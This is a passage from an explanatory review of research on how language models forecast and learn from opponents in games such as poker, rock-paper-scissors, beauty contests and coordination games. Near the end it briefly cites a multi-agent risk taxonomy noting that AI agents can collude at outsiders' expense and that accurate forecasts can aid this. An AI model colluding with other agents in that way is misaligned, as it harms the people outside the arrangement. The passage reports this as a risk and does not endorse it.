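A well-calibrated player would be right in at least half of these cases. The whole plausible range is below 50% for the first three set-ups, so those models were overconfident when they made these captures. The last two could have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 11 points higher when it had more room to reason, but with so few captures this could easily be chance.

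On general questions, overconfidence persists in recent models. Joshi cites ConfidenceBench, which tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of them, from three companies, scored worse than a well-calibrated guesser who knows nothing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated by a wide margin. Joshi's main result may therefore exaggerate how overconfident a typical model would be about its opponent.

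The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can shrink because the model gets more answers right, even if it is no better at judging its own uncertainty. In the test by Sun and colleagues, average confidence was almost the same for GPT-3.5 (94%) and o1 (95%), but the overestimate fell from 59 points to 22 because o1 got more answers right.

That kind of progress has a limit in games, because an opponent's move can be partly random. If an opponent chooses between two moves at random with equal probability, even a perfect forecaster will be right only half the time, and a model that stays 94% sure will be 44 percentage points too confident.

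## Do language models learn from an opponent's moves and act on what they conclude?

Some recent models do. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 found patterns in the play of programmed opponents and did better than people. Older models, and models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning, often revise their forecasts badly and choose moves that don't fit those forecasts.

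To learn from an opponent, a player revises its forecast after seeing the opponent's moves, then looks for the best response to the new forecast.

### How much should a move change a forecast?

Suppose a poker opponent has a strong hand one time in five. They bet on 90% of their strong hands and 30% of their weak ones. In 100 hands, they bet on 18 strong hands and 24 weak ones, so when they bet, the chance that their hand is strong is 18 in 42, or 43%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds:

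odds after the bet = odds before the bet × (share of strong hands they bet on) / (share of weak hands they bet on)

The odds start at 1 to 4, and the bet multiplies them by 3. The new odds are 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. A second bet of the same kind would raise the chance to 69%. If the opponent bet equally often on strong and weak hands, the bet should not change the forecast.

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, a 2026 workshop paper, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B for 1,084 forecasts of an opponent's hand in two-player poker. They compared each forecast with a calculation based only on the cards, which would give 20% in the example above, and with one that also used the opponent's moves, which would give 43%.

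The model's forecasts were closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's moves. The difference was only 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was too consistent to be chance.

The model changed its forecasts three to six times as much as Bayes' rule required after seeing the opponent's moves, but the changes had almost no relation to the evidence in those moves, with a correlation of about 0.06. It revised its forecasts by roughly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak, so the revisions did little to make them more accurate.

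The model also greatly overestimated the strength of the opponent's cards. It gave "trash" hands, the weakest kind, a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect. Most poker hands are weak, and a forecast should start from that fact before taking moves into account. A player who acted on the model's forecasts would fold too many hands that were good enough to win.

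Sobotka and colleagues tested the same Llama model, along with Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and followed their revisions over whole games. In one set of games, they told the models in the prompt that the opponent was one of two types. For example, the first type might play A 28% of the time and the second 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, the model should then multiply the odds that it is facing the second type by 2.25 (63 divided by 28).

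The forecasts decoded from the models' activations followed Bayes' rule fairly well at first. By round 10, the revisions to these forecasts had become too small, and their correlation with the correct revisions had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and in The Chameleon, a game in which one player hides that they don't know a secret word, the correlation had halved by the third turn.

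Llama's revisions were therefore too large in one experiment and too small in the other. The experiments used different games and different measures. Ilanyan and Jain measured what the model stated, while the revisions that became too small were decoded from its activations. Small revisions late in a game may do little harm. If a player is already 99% sure of the opponent's type, evidence that triples the odds should raise this only to 99.7%.

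The models did worse when identifying the opponent's type required several steps. When the prompt stated how often each type played each move, the models only had to count the opponent's moves and compare the counts with those frequencies. Forecasts decoded from the larger models were right more than 75% of the time in this case, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, the models first had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy, and accuracy was sometimes close to chance. In all these games, the models had to answer immediately, without working through the steps in writing.

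Sobotka and colleagues also looked at how well Llama kept track of the opponent's past moves. In round 15, the first and most recent moves were the easiest to decode from its activations, and the middle ones were the hardest. They warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the beginning and end of a game and cheating in between, but they did not test such an opponent. A move that is hard to decode could also still influence the model's choice.

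### Finding patterns in rock-paper-scissors

A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random wins a third of the time against anyone. To win more often, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* compares four models from 2025 with 411 people from an earlier experiment. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programmed opponents. Some opponents followed a simple rule, such as playing whatever would have beaten the player's last move, 90% of the time. Others detected patterns in the player's moves and chose moves to counter them.

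Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against opponents that followed a rule, mainly because the models found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. The three models also made progress against two complicated opponents that people could not beat more often than chance. Neither the models nor the people found the pattern of the most complicated opponent.

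The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the game went on. The researchers suspect that it could not make sense of the growing record of moves.

To see how the players' strategies differed, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to make it fit a set of data. For each type of player, they chose the simplest program that predicted the player's moves almost as well as the most accurate one.

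All the programs count the opponent's past moves to forecast the next one. For people and GPT OSS 120B, the program keeps three counts, one for each move. For the two Gemini models it keeps nine, because it counts separately after each possible previous move, and for GPT-5.1 it keeps 27.

Suppose an opponent repeats the sequence rock, paper, scissors. A player who keeps three counts, one for each move, learns only that the opponent plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help forecast the next one. A player who keeps nine counts, one for each pair of consecutive moves, soon learns that paper always follows rock, and can play scissors whenever the opponent has just played rock.

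People may still be able to exploit this opponent without forecasting its moves, because their program also records how well each of their own moves has done after each combination of previous moves. A person could learn that scissors tends to win in certain situations without predicting that the opponent will play paper. GPT OSS 120B's program records only how well each move has done overall, so it can't learn this way.

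The programs are hypotheses about how the players chose, since different strategies can produce similar moves. The human program also describes an average player, and experts might track more complicated patterns.

People and models both did worse against opponents that tried to predict them. None of the fitted programs takes into account that the opponent may also be forecasting.

### Adjusting to the opponent's depth of reasoning

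*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether players can adjust to opponents who reason at different depths. The study compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were repeated runs of just four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model.

In one part of the experiment, people, GPT-5 and DeepSeek played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. Players gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. Its score rose by about 0.06 points per round for each extra step the program reasoned, while people's scores fell by about 0.03 and DeepSeek's fell by 0.23.

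The researchers then applied a mathematical model to each player's moves to estimate how deeply the player thought the opponent was reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 correctly reasoned one step further than each of the three programs, while people did so reliably only against the simplest one.

These implied forecasts are uncertain. The researchers left out the 45% of rounds in which the mathematical model could not assign a clear expectation to the player. In the remaining rounds, players who more often reasoned at the right depth did not score significantly higher. GPT-5 clearly played well, but there is weaker evidence that it did so by judging the opponent's depth of reasoning.

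The comparison with people was also uneven. GPT-5 could see a record of the last ten rounds and take as long as it needed, while people had to remember the moves and choose within three seconds. Each run of GPT-5 faced only one opponent, while people played all three in a row and had to notice when a strategy that had worked against one no longer worked against the next.

GPT-5 did not outperform people in the second game, the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects, and by shirking if not. A program played the employer for 150 rounds. It tracked the employee's choices and estimated what the employee had learned to expect from it.

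Sohail and colleagues also tested the three older models with a prompt that asked them to forecast the employer's choice before each round.

| Employee | Points per round | Share of rounds worked | Points per round when asked for a forecast | Share of rounds worked when asked for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | 34% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% | 27.8 | 47% |
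| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% | 25.1 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | – | 22.4 | 23% |

When they were not asked for a forecast, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time, which an employer can counter by inspecting every time. Asking for a forecast improved the scores of all three models, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as people.

But only GPT-4.1's forecasts were better than chance. DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned much more than before, so accurate forecasts can't explain their improvement. A more likely reason is that the models became less predictable. DeepSeek, for example, had switched choices between rounds less than 1% of the time, and now switched 39% of the time.

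The paper is also unclear about whether the model chose its own move after making the forecast. The methods section describes the model making both the forecast and the choice, but a figure caption could mean that the forecast automatically determined the choice. If it did, the higher scores are not evidence that the models can act on their own forecasts.

### Learning or a fixed expectation?

A model can beat an opponent without learning anything if the opponent happens to behave as the model expects. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six models and a group of people played rock-paper-scissors against two programs. Each program follows a simple rule, so a player who works out the rule can beat it. The table shows how many more rounds, on average, the players won than the program did.

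| What the program does after it loses | What it does after it wins | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the move that beats its last one | Repeats its move | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Repeats its move | Switches to the move that its last one beats | +6.4 | −6.4 |

People beat both programs, but the models beat the first and lost to the second. One fixed expectation could explain both of the models' results. For example, a model that has just beaten rock with paper might expect its opponent to switch to paper, and so play scissors next. Scissors wins against the first program, which does switch to paper, but loses to the second, which plays rock again. A model that learned from its losses would have stopped playing scissors in this situation.

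Habit may have helped people too. They tend to repeat a move that has just won, which is the right response to the second program. Zheng and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, so they can't tell whether people had worked out the rule.

DeepSeek-R1 won about 20 fewer rounds than the second program, even though it reasons at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was the only model that beat both programs, and its average lead over the second was less than one round.

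In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that language models keep the same level of reasoning throughout a game. Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters played a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and then gradually contribute less. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and did not drop in the last round, when a selfish player has nothing left to gain by contributing.

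This is weak evidence that the models failed to learn, because they played against other copies of the same model. People often contribute less after seeing others contribute less. If everyone in a group keeps contributing the same amount, even a player who learns perfectly will keep expecting that amount. To test whether a model fails to learn or simply has no change to learn from, a researcher could put it in a group with programmed players whose contributions fall.

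### Do models act on their forecasts?

Sobotka and colleagues found that, for four of five facts, forecasts decoded from their three models' activations were more accurate than the forecasts the models stated. The four included the opponent's mix of moves, the opponent's card in poker and the identity of the hidden player in The Chameleon. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder decoding method.

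When the model chose its move, its activations therefore often contained the information needed for a good forecast. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the activations directly, which is called steering. For example, they might push the activations towards the pattern that the probe associated with an opponent who often plays A. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to its choices against an opponent who really played that way.

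In the repeated two-move games, steering moved the choices closer to the target in about 70% of trials, where 50% would be chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, it did so in only about 50%.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the forecasts only weakly influence the models' choices. Another possibility is that the probe finds accurate information that the model doesn't use to choose. Changing that information would then have little effect, even though the forecast the model does use might be elsewhere in the activations and strongly influence its choices.

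The researchers also wrote the decoded forecast into the prompt. This changed the models' moves considerably but did not consistently earn them more.

One reason was a bias towards the first option on the list. When A, the first option, was the best response to the decoded forecast, the models often chose it with a probability above 90%. They chose B much less reliably when it was the best response, even if the forecast clearly favoured it. Putting the forecast in the prompt reduced this bias but did not remove it.

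If a model chooses an option because it is listed first, researchers cannot reliably infer its forecast from its move. Suppose option A is listed first and is the best response to an opponent who cooperates. A researcher who sees the model choose A would conclude that it expected cooperation, even if it expected the opposite. Swapping the order of the options in half of the games would reveal the mistake.

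People also often fail to act on their forecasts, but the comparison with models is indirect. Sobotka and colleagues did not test people, and they compared the models' moves with decoded forecasts rather than stated ones.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's human players showed deeper thinking when asked for a forecast, whereas the three models' stated forecasts were usually less accurate than the information in their activations. Asking the models for forecasts could therefore make them seem less informed than they were.

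Models don't always act on their conclusions, even when they write out their reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports a "knowing–doing" gap in models playing poker, in which their moves did not follow from their reasoning. The models also lost to traditional poker programs.

### When the best response is more than one move ahead

In a repeated game, a player can forecast the next move correctly, choose the best response to it and still do badly. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat player, who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

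Defecting scores more in any single round, so an agent that looks only at the next move always defects. It scores 10 points in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 28 over ten rounds, while an agent that always cooperates scores 60. The defecting agent may forecast every move correctly and still do worse, because it treats the opponent's future moves as fixed when they depend on its own.

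Liu and his co-authors found that in repeated rock-paper-scissors and Colonel Blotto, their agents needed both a system for forecasting the opponent's moves and a separate step that turned the forecasts into a change of strategy.

Newer models may be worse at forecasting an opponent's move than at responding to a forecast. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) examines games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed because it misjudged how many steps of reasoning the game required, not because it miscalculated the best responses. This fits the earlier finding that recent models respond well when a researcher supplies the forecast. Models in this study were also more accurate when their chain of thought explicitly considered what the other players believed, though this might be because such reasoning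 is easier on easier problems.

### Why do the results differ?

Newer models are better at finding patterns in an opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* cites an earlier study of ten-round rock-paper-scissors games in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. GPT-5.1 outperformed people in the 2026 comparison, but those games were much longer, which gave it more time to find patterns.

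But age explains only part of the difference. The versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 that Sohail and colleagues tested came out less than four months apart, yet GPT-5 earned 44% more in the inspection game under the same prompt. GPT-5 reasons before it answers. GPT-4.1 did so only when the prompt asked it for a forecast, and then it matched GPT-5. The experiments with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss allowed no written reasoning, so they show only how these models decide without it.

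The results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT OSS 120B show that written reasoning is not enough by itself. The task also matters. In rock-paper-scissors, the player can see the opponent's past moves and finds out after every round whether the forecast was right. In poker, the cards change with every hand, and a bet may reveal little about them. To interpret a bet, the player also needs to know how the opponent plays with good and bad cards.

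The strongest results also come from games against programs, which follow their rules much more consistently than people do, so a model's ability to find such a rule may not help it much in predicting people. In Huang and colleagues' recorded beauty contests with people, GPT-5.4 won half as often as the older GPT-4.1.

Researchers also measured different things. The evidence that recent models learn well comes mostly from wins and points, while much of the evidence that models learn badly comes from their forecasts. These measures can give different results, as when DeepSeek and Gemini earned more in the inspection game despite forecasting no better than chance. Strong models can also make poor forecasts. GPT-5.4 is newer than the GPT-5 model that beat people at rock-paper-scissors, but in the hide-and-seek games by Xie and colleagues, some of its forecasts were less accurate than always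 guessing 50%.

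## What causes these errors, and what reduces them?

Researchers have suggested that language models misjudge others because of the text they learn from, the way developers train them, or the game theory they memorised. Only chat tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, has been tested directly on a large scale. It made forecasts of people worse in long interactions but better in single decisions. The best-supported remedies fit a model or its prompts to records of people's actual choices. These remedies improve forecasts of people, but there is little evidence that they improve forecasts of AI systems.

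### Comparing models before and after chat tuning

Developers first train a network to continue text, which produces a base model. They then tune it to give answers that people approve of, and they also train many recent models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Comparing a model before and after one of these stages shows what the stage changed.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their chat-tuned versions. They gave each model the record of a game up to a human player's decision and took its forecast from the probabilities it assigned to answers such as "accept" and "reject". The version whose forecasts correlated more strongly with the human choices won the comparison. The table leaves out pairs in which a model seldom gave a usable answer or both models forecast poorly.

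| What the models forecast | Base version won | Tuned version won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may lie | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Ten-round games with two moves | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with two moves | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within games. In the first round of bargaining, the tuned version won 61 comparisons to 32, but in later rounds it lost 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues think tuning teaches models how people should behave, which is a good guide to a first move but a poor one once players start to retaliate or bluff.

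Their explanation is that tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on how much raters like it:

probability after tuning ∝ probability before tuning × exp(r / β)

Here r is the reward for the answer, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a base model assigns a 70% chance to cooperation and 30% to retaliation, and the reward for cooperation is higher by 2β. Tuning then multiplies the odds of cooperation by about 7.4, and the chance of retaliation falls to 5.5%. The experiment supports this account only indirectly, because it measured which version forecast better, not how much probability each assigned to retaliation.

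Base models still beat their tuned versions 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation combined when the researchers asked for a prediction of what a human would do. This suggests that the original prompt doesn't fully explain the tuned models' errors, although it put them in the participant's role and may have led them to answer for themselves instead of forecasting.

The human players faced language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have behaved differently from people playing each other. The comparison also covers only models with public weights and does not isolate the effect of training models to reason.

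### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

Written text may make people look more consistent than they are, because writers edit what they say and explain their choices afterwards. This is still a conjecture. Liu and colleagues compared different models, not stages of training, so their results on gambles can't separate the effect of the text from that of later training.

Shapira and colleagues' one-shot games offer some evidence against the idea that text alone makes models expect textbook play. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.41 for the tuned models' forecasts and 0.28 for the base models'. If the idea were right, the base models' forecasts should have had a higher correlation. Tuning moved forecasts towards the equilibrium, but they still followed it less closely than people's choices did. However, random errors also lower a correlation,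 so the base models' forecasts may just have been noisier.

Training a model to give correct answers brings its own moves closer to optimal. In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), training on economics problems raised a model's accuracy on them from 48% to 63%, and the model then played the equilibrium more often in games it had not seen. But a player can choose the equilibrium move without expecting others to do the same.

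Other results suggest that reasoning doesn't always make models less like people. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in coordination games, ordinary models coordinated in 17% to 33% of pairings. GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, did so in 44% to 56%, about as often as people. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), models and people judged the expected payoffs of 121 games. Reasoning models came closer than other models to both people's judgements and the theoretical optimum. Both studies compare different models, so they can't isolate the effect of training.

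The training reward may matter more than whether the model reasons. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a chain of thought made forecasts of people's choices between gambles follow expected value more closely. But *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who rewarded a model for predicting people's risky choices and found that its chain of thought contributed to its accuracy.

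Training for agreeableness might make models expect too much goodwill from others. Shapira and colleagues' comparison can't test this because it uses correlation, which would be the same if a model put every chance of acceptance 20 points too high. Tuning can distort a model's own choices. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites moral dilemmas in which tuned models had a bias of 45 percentage points towards doing nothing, compared with 5 for people. But tuning does not always make models more cooperative, since cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's chat models. A researcher could test the effect on forecasts by asking a base model and its tuned version how much people give in a dictator game, then comparing their average answers with real gifts.

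Textbook game theory in the training data is a plausible cause of some odd guesses. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had four models play the two-person beauty contest, where 0 always wins or ties. None of the models chose 0, although 10% of students and 36% of professionals had done so in an earlier experiment. The researchers suspect that the models relied on training data about the many-player version, but did not test this by changing that data.

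Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, moved the range of the two-person guessing game from 0–100 to 100–200. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a valid number less often than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers take as a sign that the larger model relied more on familiar examples. They also tested whether the new guesses matched the old ones after subtracting 100, but this isn't a fair test because the change of range also changes the reasoning. Random guesses in the new range average 150, and two thirds of that is 100, the lowest number allowed. A level-1 player who guesses 33 in the usual game should therefore guess 100 in the new one, which becomes 0, not 33, after the subtraction.

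### Training on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They trained it to predict only the choices, not the surrounding instructions.

Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data with an average error (negative log-likelihood) of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning. A forecaster would get these scores by always giving the actual choice a probability of 64% and 56%, respectively.

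Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in several kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, including economic games. But its training data come largely from experiments on learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues plan to add more economic games.

Training a model on human choices can reproduce human blind spots, which is a problem for anyone using it to forecast AI systems. In a task based on four economic games, Centaur simulated participants who had to predict the choices of either people or an artificial agent. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial agent. Binz and colleagues count this in Centaur's favour, because the human participants had also struggled to predict the artificial agent. The agent was not a language model, so Centaur might do better or worse with one.

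Critics question whether Centaur behaves like a person when it runs on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it choose repeatedly between two options that paid off 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 rounds, the payoff rates swapped. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it had to respond to its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data in this task came from a mathematical model of learning, not from people.

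In another choice task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left. Using different measures, Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task. On a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur was worse than a purpose-built model both at predicting people and at imitating them.

These failures matter more to a player who has to imagine how a whole game will unfold than to one who sees each move before forecasting the next. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories found in Centaur's simulated data can apply to real people, but in a task where each choice was independent of the last, an advantage that repeated games lack.

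*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's results should be interpreted in light of its training data. Good forecasts for new participants in a familiar experiment don't guarantee good forecasts in an unfamiliar game. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the mechanisms behind it. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it is less relevant to forecasting because a forecast can be accurate without an explanation.

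### Supplying the opponent's past play

A record of a player's past moves can help a model predict that player, but only if the model interprets it well. In Shapira and colleagues' games, the tuned models lost their advantage as soon as there were past moves to interpret. Zheng and colleagues found that models adapted to changes more slowly than people did. The gain may be small when the target is another AI system, judging by how poorly models in *Strangers to Themselves* predicted one another from such records.

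None of these experiments tested the same model on the same decisions with and without the record of past play, so they can't show how much that record improves its forecasts. Such a test would also need to compare the model's forecasts with those of a simple rule. Namazova and colleagues point out that always predicting a repeat of the last choice can be right on most rounds and still miss every change of strategy, which is when a forecast is most valuable.

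Training might help models anticipate what others will do, so that they rely less on reacting. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 was good at interpreting information in a word game but weaker at predicting and influencing the other player. The paper's training method raised the players' scores in conversation games, but higher scores alone don't show that forecasts improved.

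### Describing the players

Giving a model a persona often changes its guesses very little. In the two-person beauty contest, Trencsenyi and colleagues gave models the persona of a first-year student or an expert professor.

| Player | No description | As a student | As a professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 28.9 | 25.2 |
| People | – | 35.6 | 27.7 |

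The descriptions moved GPT-4o in the right direction but left it more than 17 points below both groups of people. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the model was good at forecasting its opponent, because playing this game well does not require a forecast.

Trencsenyi and colleagues tried to make models think more like people by having them forecast the opponent's guess in one step and choose their own in another. For Claude 3.5 Haiku without a character description, this reduced the distance between its guesses and people's from 22.1 to 14.3 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the distance rose from 18.6 to 20.4. The researchers compared the models' final guesses with human guesses, so the results don't show whether the forecasts improved.

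Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, had more success by describing a whole population instead of a typical person. They started from the shekel game, in which a player earns a bonus for asking for exactly one shekel less than the other player. They wrote prompts for different depths of reasoning, had GPT-4o play with each, and searched for the mixture that best matched a sample of fewer than 200 human choices. They then checked the mixture on variants of the game.

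This check matters because a prompt can fit one game for the wrong reason. An instruction to offer between $6 and $9 might match what people give from $20 in a dictator game, but it is impossible to follow with only $5. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one version of the shekel game but failed on others.

In four new games, the fitted mixture reduced GPT-4o's prediction error by 53% to 73%. Manning and Horton then defined a set of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without special instructions, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did.

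This is the strongest evidence that a remedy improves forecasts of people and carries over to new games. But all the games are derived from the shekel game, and the tests covered only people's first moves. The mixture would probably forecast newer AI opponents badly, since it reflects how deeply people reason. A researcher could fit another mixture to AI systems' choices, but would have to update it as the systems changed.

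### Simulating opponents before choosing

Another approach is to have a program build up the levels of reasoning and test moves against them. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, tried three such algorithms with Llama 2 70B. One of them works as follows in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields:

1. The program starts with a level-0 strategy. It can ask the model for a move many times and use the frequencies of the answers, but in Colonel Blotto it started from random moves.
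2. It draws a move from an earlier level, tells the model that the opponent will probably play it, and asks for a reply. It repeats this to collect a set of candidate moves.
3. It draws a sample of moves from all the earlier levels, calculates each candidate's average payoff against them, and records the winner. It does this many times with new samples.
4. Each candidate's share of wins becomes its probability in the next level's strategy. If one division of troops wins 30% of the comparisons, the new strategy uses it 30% of the time.
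5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for each further level.

A simpler algorithm draws only from the level directly below. In Colonel Blotto, it cycled between strategies because each new one beat the previous one but could lose to the one before that. The third algorithm calculates a Nash equilibrium among the moves found so far and asks the model for replies to it. The table shows how much an opponent could gain by exploiting each final strategy, where 0 is best and the scale depends on the game.

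| Game | Replies to the level below | Replies to all earlier levels | Replies to the equilibrium so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordering four tennis players against a rival team | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

When Kempinski and colleagues asked the model directly for a move in Colonel Blotto, 12 of the 13 moves it favoured were easy to beat. In head-to-head play, all three algorithms did at least as well as this basic prompt and a version with a chain of thought. In the shekel game, however, they only tied with both.

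These algorithms improve a model's moves but not its forecasts, because the simulated opponents come from the model's own answers and the procedure doesn't check whether real opponents play that way. A strategy that is hard to exploit can also miss easy gains against a weak opponent. The method applies to any game in which a program can calculate the payoffs, but Kempinski and colleagues tested it only against strategies from the same language model. For play against people, a program could replace the level-0 strategy with a population like Manning and Horton's, so that it tests replies to a forecast supported by some evidence.

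## How do forecasting errors cause harm among AI agents?

A wrong forecast causes harm when it changes what an agent does. The agent may abandon a joint task that would have succeeded, turn down a deal that would have left it better off, or trust another agent that means to cheat. Simple arithmetic shows how each failure works, but the evidence that they happen among language models comes almost entirely from theory and simulations.

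*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want. Miscoordination is a failure among agents with the same goal. In conflict, agents whose goals partly differ reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation at the expense of outsiders, as when sellers work together to keep prices high. Bad forecasts can cause miscoordination and conflict, whereas good ones can help agents collude.

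### Giving up on a partner

In the stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. Suppose each gets 4 if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts it alone gets 0, and a hare is always worth 3. If a player thinks the partner will hunt the stag with probability p, the stag is worth 4p on average. It beats the hare only if p is above three quarters. In general, if success pays R, failure pays S and staying out pays H, cooperation pays when

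p > (H − S) / (R − S)

Suppose the partner hunts the stag 80% of the time, but the player forecasts 70%. The player expects an average payoff of 2.8 from hunting the stag, so catches a hare instead. The table shows the actual average payoff of each choice.

| | Player hunts the stag | Player catches a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player's payoff | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Partner's payoff | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.6 |

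The error lowers the player's payoff by 0.2 and the partner's by 3.2. An agent that learns only from its own payoffs would therefore have little reason to correct the forecast.

The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. A partner who keeps getting nothing will start catching hares too, and both players then get 3 a round instead of 4. A researcher who measured the forecasts only after this switch would find them accurate.

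An error matters here only if it moves the forecast across the threshold. If the partner hunts the stag 99% of the time, a forecast of 80% is 19 points too low but does no harm. Larger teams have less room for error. If a project with the same payoffs needs all five members of a team, and each cooperates independently with the same probability, that probability has to be above 93% for cooperation to pay. With ten members, it has to be above 97%. In the team of five, forecasting 92% for members who cooperate 95% of the time is enough to stop the project.

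### Misjudging how deeply a partner thinks

Partners can also fail because they misjudge how far ahead the other is thinking. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fixed the depth of reasoning of language model agents and measured how well pairs of them did. In one game, two agents repeatedly picked A or B at the same time, seeing only each other's previous pick. Each earned 5 points if their picks differed and nothing if they matched, up to a total of 75.

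As in level-k reasoning, each agent expected its partner to reason one level below it, except for level-0 agents, which made no forecast. Suppose both agents have just picked A. A level-0 agent might react by switching to B. A level-1 agent expects that switch and stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B. This would explain the average scores.

| | Partner at level 0 | Partner at level 1 | Partner at level 2 |
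|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at level 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Agent at level 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Agent at level 2 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Pairs of agents always succeeded if their reasoning levels were one apart and failed every time otherwise. Deeper reasoning alone did not help, since two level-2 agents did as badly as two level-0 agents.

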